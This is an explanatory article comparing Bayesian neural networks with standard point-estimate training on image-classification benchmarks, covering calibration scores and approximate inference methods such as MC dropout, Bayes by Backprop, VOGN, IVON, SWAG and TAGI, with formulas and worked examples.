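# Bayesian neural networks and standard backpropagation on image-classification benchmarks: what accuracy and calibration comparisons establish

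## Networks with one set of weights, networks with a distribution over weights, and how their predictions are scored

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. Ordinary training produces a single value for each weight, known as a point estimate, so the result is called a point-estimate network. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over its weights, based on how plausible each setting of the weights is given the training data. Its prediction is an average over these settings, weighted by plausibility. Researchers have worked on approximations to that average since the early 1990s. To test a new one, they usually train an image classifier with it and a similar classifier in the ordinary way, then compare their error rates and measures of uncertainty.

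Most of these comparisons use one of three image collections. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes.

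Two classifiers that get the same share of test images right can still differ widely in confidence, the probability each gives to the class it picks. This is why it can matter how a classifier got its weights, even when accuracy is the same. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples of decisions that depend on accurate confidence. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network has low confidence, and an automated diagnosis with low confidence should go to a human doctor.

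Networks with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration, and Bayesian networks are not always better calibrated. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues, 2019) reports results for a small network, LeNet-5, trained on CIFAR-10 in several ways. Ordinary training gave 67.67% accuracy, and Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout), a Bayesian method that switches units off at random and averages the varying predictions, gave 67.65%. The ordinary network's confidence differed from its accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the dropout network's by 8.7. The Bayesian method was better calibrated on a larger network, AlexNet, trained without cropped or flipped copies of the images. Ordinary training gave 67.9% accuracy and an average gap of 26.2 points, while VOGN (Variational Online Gauss-Newton), another Bayesian method, gave 69.0% accuracy and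 a gap of 2.4 points.

### One set of weights

For each image, the last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities that add up to one:

$$\hat p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that probability is the confidence. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Doubling the logits changes them to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy is unaffected, but the confidence rises by about 20 percentage points.

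Temperature scaling recalibrates a trained network by dividing all its logits by one number, fitted on held-out data, which raises or lowers its confidence in every prediction. Minderer and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, examined networks before and after this step, because a difference in overall confidence can hide other trends between models.

Training proceeds in small steps, and each step has a forward and a backward pass. In the forward pass the network computes probabilities for some training images, and a loss function measures how bad they are. For classifiers the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability of the right class, averaged over the images. In the backward pass, backpropagation works out how the loss would change with each weight. It applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the output back towards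 the input, and so avoids repeating calculations that the layers share. The weights then move a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, write the update as

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla_w L(w)$$

where $w$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla_w L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies this rule with a gradient estimated from a random subset of the data. Adam, a popular alternative, also keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to give each weight its own step size, as Duarte, Seljak and Terao explain in *Machine Learning* (2025).

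The subset is a batch, and the number of images in it is the batch size. One change to the weights is a parameter update, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The three quantities fit together in a simple formula:

$$\text{updates}=\frac{\text{epochs}\times\text{training-set size}}{\text{batch size}}$$

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* illustrates an epoch with 1,000 training examples and a batch size of 50, which takes 20 updates. On CIFAR-10, an epoch takes 3,125 updates at a batch size of 16 and about 391 at a batch size of 128. Fifty epochs therefore take 156,250 updates at the smaller batch size and about 19,500 at the larger, so the number of epochs alone does not show how much training a network received.

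Nothing in this procedure forces confidence to match accuracy. According to Guo and colleagues, a mismatch can arise because, once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities of the right classes closer to one. In one of their runs, a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) became better at picking classes while its probabilities got worse, with test error falling from 29% to 27% as the loss on the test images rose.

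### A distribution over weights

Bayesian training starts from a prior, $p(w)$, a distribution that expresses which weight settings are plausible before any data come in. It is usually a Gaussian centred on zero. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data $D$ to give the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'$$

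The likelihood, $p(D\mid w)$, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the training labels. Weights that fit the data well and are not very improbable under the prior have high posterior density.

Ordinary training is closer to this than it may look. Taking minus the logarithm of the posterior gives

$$-\log p(w\mid D)=-\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)-\log p(w)+\text{constant}$$

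where $x_i$ is a training image and $y_i$ its label. The sum is the usual classification loss, apart from the averaging. With a Gaussian prior, $-\log p(w)$ is a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which many practitioners add to the loss anyway to limit overfitting. So a point-estimate network that uses such a penalty is an attempt to find the peak of a posterior. A Bayesian neural network tries to use the rest of the posterior as well.

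It does so when it predicts. For a new image $x$, the Bayesian model average weighs the prediction of every weight setting by that setting's posterior density. In practice the integral becomes an average over $C$ sampled settings:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}p(y\mid x,w^{(c)})$$

Averaging predictions over sampled weight settings can reveal uncertainty that a single setting does not show. Suppose three sampled settings classify an odd-looking image as cat, dog and truck respectively, each with 90% confidence and the remaining 10% split evenly between the other two classes. Their average gives each class a third. On an ordinary picture of a cat, where all three settings give cat 90%, the average is also 90%. Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020), in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe this as the main aim of such networks, with agreement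 between sampled settings signalling low uncertainty and disagreement signalling high uncertainty.

Samples from the posterior are hard to obtain. Neither integral above has a closed-form solution, because a network's output is a complicated nonlinear function of its weights. Brute force is also infeasible, since trying just two values for each of 100 weights would take $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, passes through the training data, and image classifiers have thousands to millions of weights. The posterior also has many separate regions of high density, which standard sampling methods handle poorly. Practical methods therefore replace $p(w\mid D)$ with a simpler distribution $q(w)$, often a Gaussian, and sample from that. Osawa and colleagues drew ten weight settings per test image, which requires ten forward passes where a point-estimate network needs one. The "Bayesian" rows of benchmark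 tables nearly always report averages over some $q$, which may or may not closely resemble the true posterior.

The prior is also regularly criticized, because nobody has much insight into what value an individual weight in a deep network should have. Duarte and colleagues conclude that a prior over weights is "hardly well-justified", though they add that the resulting model may still predict well.

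Keeping a distribution over weights offers a way to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the image itself. A scrawled digit may be a 4 or a 9, and more training digits would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having seen too little data, and it should shrink as the training set grows. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, adds that even "irreducible" aleatoric uncertainty can shrink if someone measures something more, such as the pen strokes that made the digit. In a Bayesian neural network, aleatoric uncertainty appears in $p(y\mid x,w)$, the prediction from a single setting of the weights, and epistemic uncertainty appears as spread in $p(w\mid D)$.

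The most common way to measure the split uses entropy, $-\sum_k \hat p_k\log\hat p_k$, which is zero when one class gets all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction counts as total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual predictions as aleatoric, and the difference as epistemic. In the cat, dog and truck example, the total is 1.10 and each setting's prediction has entropy 0.39, so about 0.70 is epistemic. If all three settings had given each class a probability of one third, the averaged prediction would have been the same, but the epistemic part would have been zero.

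Researchers disagree about how far to rely on the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Duarte and colleagues call it ambiguous and point out that it looks backwards in physics, their own field, where statistical uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further, arguing that the two-way view contains contradictions and proposing a replacement. The dispute matters less for benchmark tables, because most of their scores use only the averaged probabilities and so don't penalize a network for attributing its uncertainty to the wrong source.

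### What the "backpropagation" label means

Comparison tables often have a row marked "BP", for backpropagation, next to rows for Bayesian methods. This contrast is misleading if read literally, because most of the Bayesian methods use backpropagation too. Nearly every such table compares a single setting of the weights with a distribution over them. *Analytically Tractable Inference in Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Goulet, 2021) has separate rows for BP, MC dropout and VOGN in its CIFAR-10 table, but describes the competitors in its text as "deterministic or Bayesian neural networks trained with backpropagation". Its BP row for the network ResNet-18 repeats the figures that Osawa and colleagues had published for the same network under the name "Adam". VOGN uses gradients to adjust the mean and spread of a Gaussian over the weights, in an update much like Adam's. Another method in the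 Osawa comparison is called Bayes by Backprop.

The exception is Nguyen and Goulet's own method, TAGI (Tractable Approximate Gaussian Inference). It treats weights and observations as jointly Gaussian and updates the weights with closed-form formulas instead of gradient descent. *Tractable Approximate Gaussian Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Goulet, Nguyen and Amiri, 2020) presented it as "a viable alternative to gradient backpropagation". A TAGI row and a BP row therefore differ in both the learning algorithm and the use of a distribution over weights, and a gap between them could come from either.

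Early papers used "backpropagation network" as the name for a kind of model, without contrasting it with Bayesian methods. MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) showed how to put error bars on a network's weights and outputs and how to choose the strength of the weight penalty by Bayesian reasoning. MacKay argued in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992) that a classifier's output should come from averaging over the posterior, and proposed a computationally light approximation that moderated the outputs of the single most probable network. In the same year, Neal reported training such networks with hybrid Monte Carlo, a sampling method that researchers now call Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They use it as a reference for the true posterior, though it takes a great deal of computation. Neal's book based on that work, *Bayesian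 Learning for Neural Networks* (1996), argued that Bayesian methods allow complex networks without the usual fear of overfitting.

### The scores

For each image $i$ of $n$ test images, let $y_i$ be the correct class, $\hat p_{ik}$ the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$, $\hat y_i$ the class with the highest probability, and $\hat p_i$ that highest probability, called the confidence. A point-estimate network takes the probabilities $\hat p_{ik}$ from one softmax output, while a Bayesian neural network averages the softmax outputs over sampled weights. The scoring formulas are the same for both.

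Accuracy is the share of images where the top class is right, and the error rate is one minus accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1(\hat y_i=y_i)$$

Here $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The size of $\hat p_i$ does not enter.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the log of the probability given to the right class. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a perfect forecast:

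$$\text{NLL}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\hat p_{i,y_i},\qquad \text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\hat p_{ik}-\mathbf 1(k=y_i)\bigr)^2$$

Lower is better for both negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score. Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to three classes. If the first class is right, the image adds 0.105 to the NLL sum and 0.015 to the Brier sum. If the second class is right, it adds 3.0 and 1.715. A network that gave the right class a probability of zero would add at most 2 to the Brier sum, but its NLL would be infinite, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate NLL. In expectation, each score is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Both scores can also improve when the network picks the right class more often, so a lower score may reflect better accuracy, better confidence estimates or both.

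Expected calibration error (ECE) tries to isolate the confidence. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. As Guo and colleagues put it, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To estimate how far a network is from that, one sorts the test images into $M$ bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

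$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of images in bin $m$. Suppose 100 test images fall into three of ten equal-width bins and the other seven are empty:

| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
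| 0.7–0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The ECE is 0.010 + 0.045 + 0.025 = 0.08, or eight percentage points. The classifier is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, and taking absolute values keeps these errors from cancelling. Researchers can choose the number of bins (Osawa and colleagues used 20). A classifier with a low ECE may not be useful. For example, one that gave every class a probability of 10% on a balanced ten-class test set would have an ECE of zero.

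The last common score, AUROC, needs the most care because the same name is used for different measurements. Each involves two groups of cases, positives and negatives, with a number attached to each case. For any threshold on that number, the true positive rate is the share of positives above it, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives above it. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher number than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

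In the first use, the positives are the test images that a network classifies correctly, the negatives are the ones it gets wrong, and the score that ranks them is the network's confidence. If three correct predictions have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the correct prediction has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every confidence would ruin calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged. Osawa and colleagues use this version in their main results table, where the AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 0.877 for the ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.876 for VOGN.

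The other use of AUROC groups images by a property of the data, regardless of whether the prediction was right. The groups may be familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Osawa and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then added photographs of house numbers and of indoor and outdoor scenes, which share no class with CIFAR-10, and checked whether low confidence identified the unfamiliar images. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) had proposed the highest softmax probability as a simple baseline for this task and for detecting errors, while warning that the probability alone is a misleading guide to confidence. The groups may also be one class and all the others, such as cats against all other images, with each image scored by its predicted probability of being a cat and the AUROC averaged over the ten classes.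 Separating classes is much easier for a decent classifier than detecting its own mistakes, so the same network can have an AUROC near 0.98 for classes and near 0.88 for errors.

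## How MC dropout, variational inference and Gaussian inference train a network

Bayesian methods differ in the form of $q(w)$, their approximation to the posterior, and in how they fit it. The form limits which kinds of uncertainty the network can represent, and the fitting procedure accounts for most of the computation in training.

| Method | Form of $q(w)$ | Values that define $q$, per weight | Forward passes per test image |
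|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | All the weights leaving a unit sit at their learned values or at zero | 1 | One per sample |
| Bayes by Backprop, VOGN, IVON | A separate Gaussian for each weight | 2 | One per sample |
| Laplace approximation (simplest form) | A separate Gaussian for each weight, centred on a trained network | 2 | One per sample |
| SWAG | A Gaussian with some correlations between weights | $k+2$, for a chosen rank $k$ | One per sample |
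| Probabilistic backpropagation, TAGI | A separate Gaussian for each weight | 2 | One |

### The objective behind dropout and variational inference

Variational inference turns the search for a posterior into an optimisation problem. One picks a family of simple distributions and looks for the member $q$ that is closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

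$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]=\mathbb E_{w\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right]$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute the divergence from the posterior directly, because the posterior is the unknown. But Bayes' rule can be rearranged into

$$\log p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{q}\bigl[\log p(D\mid w)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr]}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\bigr]$$

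The left side does not depend on $q$, so any change to $q$ that raises the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The ELBO contains only the likelihood, the prior and $q$.

The first term of the bound is high when weights drawn from $q$ fit the training labels. The second is a penalty that grows as $q$ moves away from the prior. Only the first term sums over the training images, so a larger training set gives the data more influence on $q$ and should make $q$ narrower.

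### MC dropout

Dropout was originally a method for reducing overfitting. For each training image, it switches off each unit in a layer with probability $r$, the dropout rate, so that the network cannot rely on any single unit. At test time, every unit usually stays on and the weights are multiplied by $1-r$, which gives one deterministic prediction.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that a network trained this way already contains an approximate posterior. Switching a unit off has the same effect as setting all the weights that leave it to zero. Let $M$ be a layer's matrix of learned weights, with one column for each unit in the layer before. The matrix that the network actually uses on a given pass is

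$$W=M\,\mathrm{diag}(z),\qquad z_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{with probability } 1-r\\ 0 & \text{with probability } r\end{cases}$$

and this random matrix defines $q$. Gal and Ghahramani then showed that the ordinary dropout loss, with the usual penalty on squared weights, approximates the negative ELBO for this $q$. Each random pattern of switched-off units is a one-sample estimate of the fit term, and the weight penalty takes the place of the divergence from the prior. Their first derivation concerned a deep Gaussian process, a model that puts a probability distribution directly over functions. In *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) they carried it over to Bayesian neural networks with Gaussian priors. That version covers convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and it requires dropout after every convolution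 as well as in the final layers.

When predicting, MC dropout keeps randomly switching units off. It runs the image through the network several times, with a new pattern each time, and averages the probabilities. Gal and Ghahramani averaged 50 passes in their convolutional experiments. Training takes no more computation than ordinary dropout and needs no extra parameters, and networks already trained with dropout can use the method without retraining. Running the passes in parallel saves time but not computation.

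MC dropout assumes an unusual posterior. If the dropout rate $r$ is 0.1 and a weight's learned value is 0.8, the weight is 0.8 in 90% of samples and 0 in the other 10%. Weights that leave the same unit become zero together, so $q$ contains strong correlations that a separate Gaussian for each weight cannot represent. But $q$ gives no probability to most weight settings. For this reason, Osawa and colleagues consider MC dropout unsuitable for continual learning, where the posterior from one task has to act as the prior for the next.

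The dropout rate largely sets the size of the resulting uncertainty. In an invented example, 100 units each add 0.5 or −0.5 to a logit when they are on. The variance of the logit across dropout patterns is $r(1-r)\times100\times0.25$, where $r$ is the dropout rate, so a rate of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of 1.5 and a rate of 0.5 gives 2.5. The calculation does not use the number of training images. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, point out that with a fixed rate the network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it cannot shrink them far without fitting the data worse. For the uncertainty to fade as data accumulate, the rate has to fall towards zero.

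Researchers usually choose the dropout rate by trying several values on held-out data. This takes a lot of compute for a large network, and much more if each layer has its own rate, since five candidate values in each of 18 layers make almost four trillion combinations. Osawa and colleagues used a single rate of 0.1 for their CIFAR-10 networks but had to lower it to 0.05 on ImageNet, and they consider this sensitivity a weakness of the method.

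Gal and colleagues propose learning the rate by gradient descent instead. When the rate can vary, the penalty for a layer with $U$ units includes a term that ordinary dropout training can ignore. Up to constants, the penalty is

$$\frac1N\left[\frac{\ell^2(1-r)}{2}\,\lVert M\rVert^2-U\,H(r)\right],\qquad H(r)=-r\log r-(1-r)\log(1-r)$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $\ell$ a constant of the prior. The entropy $H(r)$ is largest at $r=0.5$, so this term pulls the rate up towards one half, more strongly in wide layers. Its pull weakens as $N$ grows, and the fit term then drives the rate down. An on/off switch has no useful derivative, so Concrete Dropout replaces it with a smooth value that is nearly always close to 0 or 1:

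$$\tilde z=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac1t\left[\log\frac{r}{1-r}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

$u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $t$ controls how sharp the switch is, and $\tilde z$ near 1 means that the unit is off. On synthetic data, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 with ten examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. They fell, as they should with more data, but were still far from zero.

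### The factorised Gaussian and Bayes by Backprop

The most common choice of $q$ gives each weight its own independent Gaussian, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$q(w)=\prod_i\mathcal N(w_i;\,\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)$$

A Gaussian that treats the weights as independent is called factorised, mean-field or diagonal. Researchers use it because it needs only two million numbers for a million weights, while a Gaussian with all correlations needs about 500 billion. It assumes that the posterior has one peak and that learning about one weight reveals nothing about another. If the data fix only the sum of two weights, the true posterior is a long ridge along which one weight rises as the other falls. Two independent Gaussians cannot follow the ridge, so an approximation $q$ that stays on it has to be narrow in both directions and overstates how precisely the data determine the weights.

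Charles Blundell and three colleagues introduced Bayes by Backprop, a way of fitting this $q$, in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015). The difficulty is that the ELBO averages over random weights, while backpropagation needs a fixed calculation to differentiate. The solution is to move the randomness outside the parameters. For each weight, the program draws a standard Gaussian number $\varepsilon$ and sets

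$$w=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon,\qquad \sigma=\log(1+e^{\rho})$$

*BBQ-Networks* (2016), which uses the method in dialogue systems, explains that the second formula keeps $\sigma$ positive while letting the optimiser adjust $\rho$ freely. For a given $\varepsilon$, the weight $w$ is an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. A forward and a backward pass at $w$ give the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $w$. By the chain rule, the gradient for $\mu$ is $g$ and for $\sigma$ is $g\varepsilon$.

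Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\mu=0.5$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=1.5$, so the sampled weight is 0.65, and the backward pass finds $g=2$. The loss would fall if the weight were lower, so the update reduces $\mu$. The gradient for $\sigma$ is 3, so the update reduces $\sigma$ too, because the random push away from the mean made the fit worse. If pushes in both directions barely change the loss, only the penalty term acts on $\sigma$. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation $s_0$, that penalty for one weight is

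$$\log\frac{s_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{2s_0^2}-\frac12$$

which is lowest at $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=s_0$. Weights that the data do not constrain therefore drift back to the prior. Bayes by Backprop itself uses a mixture of two zero-centred Gaussians as its prior, one narrow and one wide; *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives default standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.5.

Bayes by Backprop doubles the number of parameters to train. Blundell's group argued that it should still scale well because it uses only gradient updates and operations that GPUs handle easily. Gal and Ghahramani objected that the extra parameters add little to what a network can represent and make the method too computationally demanding for convolutional networks. Sampling noise in the gradients was at least as serious a problem. Osawa and colleagues trained the small network LeNet-5 with Bayes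 by Backprop for 800 epochs, compared with 210 for Adam, and drew ten weight samples per batch in the fully connected layers. They could not train their larger networks with the method.

### VOGN beside Adam, and IVON

VOGN fits the same factorised Gaussian with a different update. Bayes by Backprop hands $\mu$ and $\rho$ to a standard optimiser as if they were ordinary weights. VOGN instead follows the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution $q$. For a Gaussian $q$, the resulting update looks a lot like Adam's. In the simplified form that Osawa and colleagues give, without momentum, Adam is

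$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\hat g(w)+\delta w}{\sqrt{s}+\kappa},\qquad s\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,s+\beta\,\bigl(\hat g(w)+\delta w\bigr)^2$$

and VOGN is

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu-\eta\,\frac{\hat g(w)+\tilde\delta\mu}{s+\tilde\delta},\qquad s\leftarrow(1-\tau\beta)\,s+\beta\,\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i(w)^2$$

$$\text{with}\quad w\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2),\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{N(s+\tilde\delta)}$$

All operations apply to each weight separately. $B$ is the batch size, $g_i$ is the gradient for image $i$, $\hat g$ is the average gradient over the batch, and $\eta$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. $\kappa$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\delta$ is the strength of the weight penalty. In VOGN, $\delta$ is the precision of the prior (one over its variance) and $\tilde\delta=\tau\delta/N$, where $\tau$ multiplies the KL penalty in the ELBO. Setting $\tau=1$ gives standard Bayesian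 inference, and smaller values make $q$ narrower.

Adam computes its gradient at the current weights, while VOGN draws random weights from the current Gaussian, computes the gradient there, and applies the correction to the mean. The two methods also compute $s$ differently. Suppose a batch has two images whose gradients for some weight are +3 and −3, and there is no weight penalty. Adam averages the gradients and then squares the result, which gives 0, while VOGN squares each gradient and then averages, which gives 9. The average of squared individual gradients approximates the curvature of the loss (how sharply the loss rises when the weight moves), which should determine the weight's uncertainty.

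VOGN computes the uncertainty of each weight directly from $s$. With 50,000 training images, a weight's standard deviation is about 0.0015 when $s+\tilde\delta=9$ and about 0.045 when $s+\tilde\delta=0.01$. The standard deviation also falls as the number of training images $N$ grows, unlike in MC dropout with a fixed rate.

Some of that uncertainty depends on tuning, however. Osawa and colleagues add a damping constant $\gamma$ to $s+\tilde\delta$ to limit the noise. They also multiply $N$ by ten on CIFAR-10, reasoning that random crops and mirror images enlarge the training set. In their ResNet-18 run $\gamma$ was 0.001 and the enlarged $N$ was 500,000, so no weight could have a standard deviation above $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.045, even if the data barely constrained it. In several other runs they raised $\tau$ gradually to 1 from a starting value between 0.05 and 0.5. They kept no uncertainty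 over the parameters of the batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations to stabilise training.

VOGN's main extra computation is finding the gradient for each training example, because standard software returns only the average. Osawa and colleagues wrote a faster routine for this, but VOGN still took two to five times as long as Adam. An epoch of ResNet-18 took 53 seconds with VOGN and 12 with Adam on CIFAR-10, and 76 and 44 seconds on ImageNet.

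IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), from Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, removes most of this overhead. It keeps the factorised Gaussian and the Adam-like form but estimates curvature without individual gradients, from the ordinary batch gradient and the noise that it has already added to the weights:

$$\hat h=\hat g(w)\,\frac{w-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

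Where the loss curves upwards, the gradient tends to be higher at samples above the mean than at samples below it, so the product is positive on average. That average equals the average curvature under $q$. A single estimate is very noisy, so IVON smooths the estimates over many updates, as Adam smooths its squared gradients. Shen and colleagues report that training with IVON takes nearly the same compute as training with Adam. Prediction with sampled weights still takes several forward passes.

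### Gaussians fitted around a trained network

The Laplace approximation leaves training alone. One trains a point-estimate network with a weight penalty, which leads to a peak $w^*$ of the posterior, and then measures the curvature of the loss there. The approximation is

$$q(w)=\mathcal N\bigl(w^*,H^{-1}\bigr)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $-\log p(w\mid D)$ at $w^*$. For a single weight with a second derivative of 400, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{400}=0.05$. The full matrix has as many entries as the square of the number of weights. In practice, people keep only its diagonal or approximate each layer's block by a product of two small matrices, known as a Kronecker factorisation. The assumption is that the posterior is one Gaussian hill whose width everywhere follows from its curvature at the top. The cost in training is an extra calculation at the end. Osawa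 and colleagues also describe a version of VOGN that computes gradients at the mean instead of at a random sample, and it ends in a Laplace approximation too.

SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian) relies on the path that ordinary training takes. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, start from a trained network and continue running SGD at a fairly high, constant learning rate, so that the weights keep wandering around a region of good solutions. Once per epoch they record the weights. The average of these records, $\bar w$, becomes the mean of $q$, and the variance of each weight across the records goes into a diagonal matrix $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$. The last $k$ deviations from the running average form the columns of a matrix $R$, which captures some of the correlations. A sample from $q$ is then

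$$\tilde w=\bar w+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(k-1)}}\,R\,z_2$$

with $z_1$ and $z_2$ vectors of standard Gaussian noise. Time per epoch hardly changes, but the method stores $k+2$ copies of the network. Each sampled network also needs new batch normalisation statistics before it can predict.

SGD's iterates may not represent the posterior accurately. Maddox and colleagues show that an earlier theoretical argument for using them this way relies on assumptions that fail in deep networks. They support the approach with measurements instead. In the directions that SGD explores, they found that the posterior around a solution is close to Gaussian and that the SWAG distribution matches its shape well.

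### Gaussian inference without gradient descent

Probabilistic backpropagation, which José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams introduced in 2015, needs no learning rate. It also gives each weight a Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. A forward pass carries means and variances through the layers and ends with $Z$, the probability that the network assigns to the observed label after averaging over its uncertain weights. A backward pass finds the derivatives of $\log Z$, and each weight then moves to

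$$\mu\leftarrow\mu+v\,\frac{\partial\log Z}{\partial\mu},\qquad v\leftarrow v-v^2\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log Z}{\partial\mu}\right)^2-2\,\frac{\partial\log Z}{\partial v}\right]$$

The variance acts as the step size, so uncertain weights move a lot and well-determined weights hardly move.

TAGI also drops the derivatives of a loss. When a label arrives, it applies the textbook formula for updating one part of a joint Gaussian after observing another. Researchers had tried related ideas since 1989 with Kalman filters, the standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. Those filters kept all the correlations between weights, so their computation grew with the square of the number of weights, while TAGI's grows in proportion to that number.

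The forward sweep starts with the products of weights and activations. The product of two Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, but its mean, variance and covariances have exact formulas. For variables $X_1,X_2,X_3$ with means $\mu_i$, variances $\sigma_i^2$ and covariances $c_{ij}$,

$$\mathbb E[X_1X_2]=\mu_1\mu_2+c_{12},\qquad \mathrm{cov}(X_3,X_1X_2)=c_{13}\mu_2+c_{23}\mu_1$$

$$\mathrm{var}(X_1X_2)=(\mu_1^2+\sigma_1^2)(\mu_2^2+\sigma_2^2)-(\mu_1\mu_2)^2+c_{12}(c_{12}+2\mu_1\mu_2)$$

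TAGI replaces each product with a Gaussian that has these moments. This is a crude approximation for one product, but a hidden unit sums many of them, and *Tractable Approximate Gaussian Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* shows by simulation that the sum quickly becomes close to Gaussian as the layer gets wider.

Next, each hidden unit's value $Z$ passes through a nonlinear activation function $\phi$. TAGI replaces the function with its tangent at the mean of $Z$, which gives

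$$\mu_A=\phi(\mu_Z),\qquad \sigma_A^2=\phi'(\mu_Z)^2\,\sigma_Z^2$$

This linear approximation takes little computation, but it is sometimes badly wrong. The ReLU function, for example, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a ReLU unit's input is Gaussian with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. The tangent at −0.1 is flat, so TAGI computes an activation of exactly zero with no uncertainty. In fact, the input is positive 46% of the time, and the average activation is 0.35.

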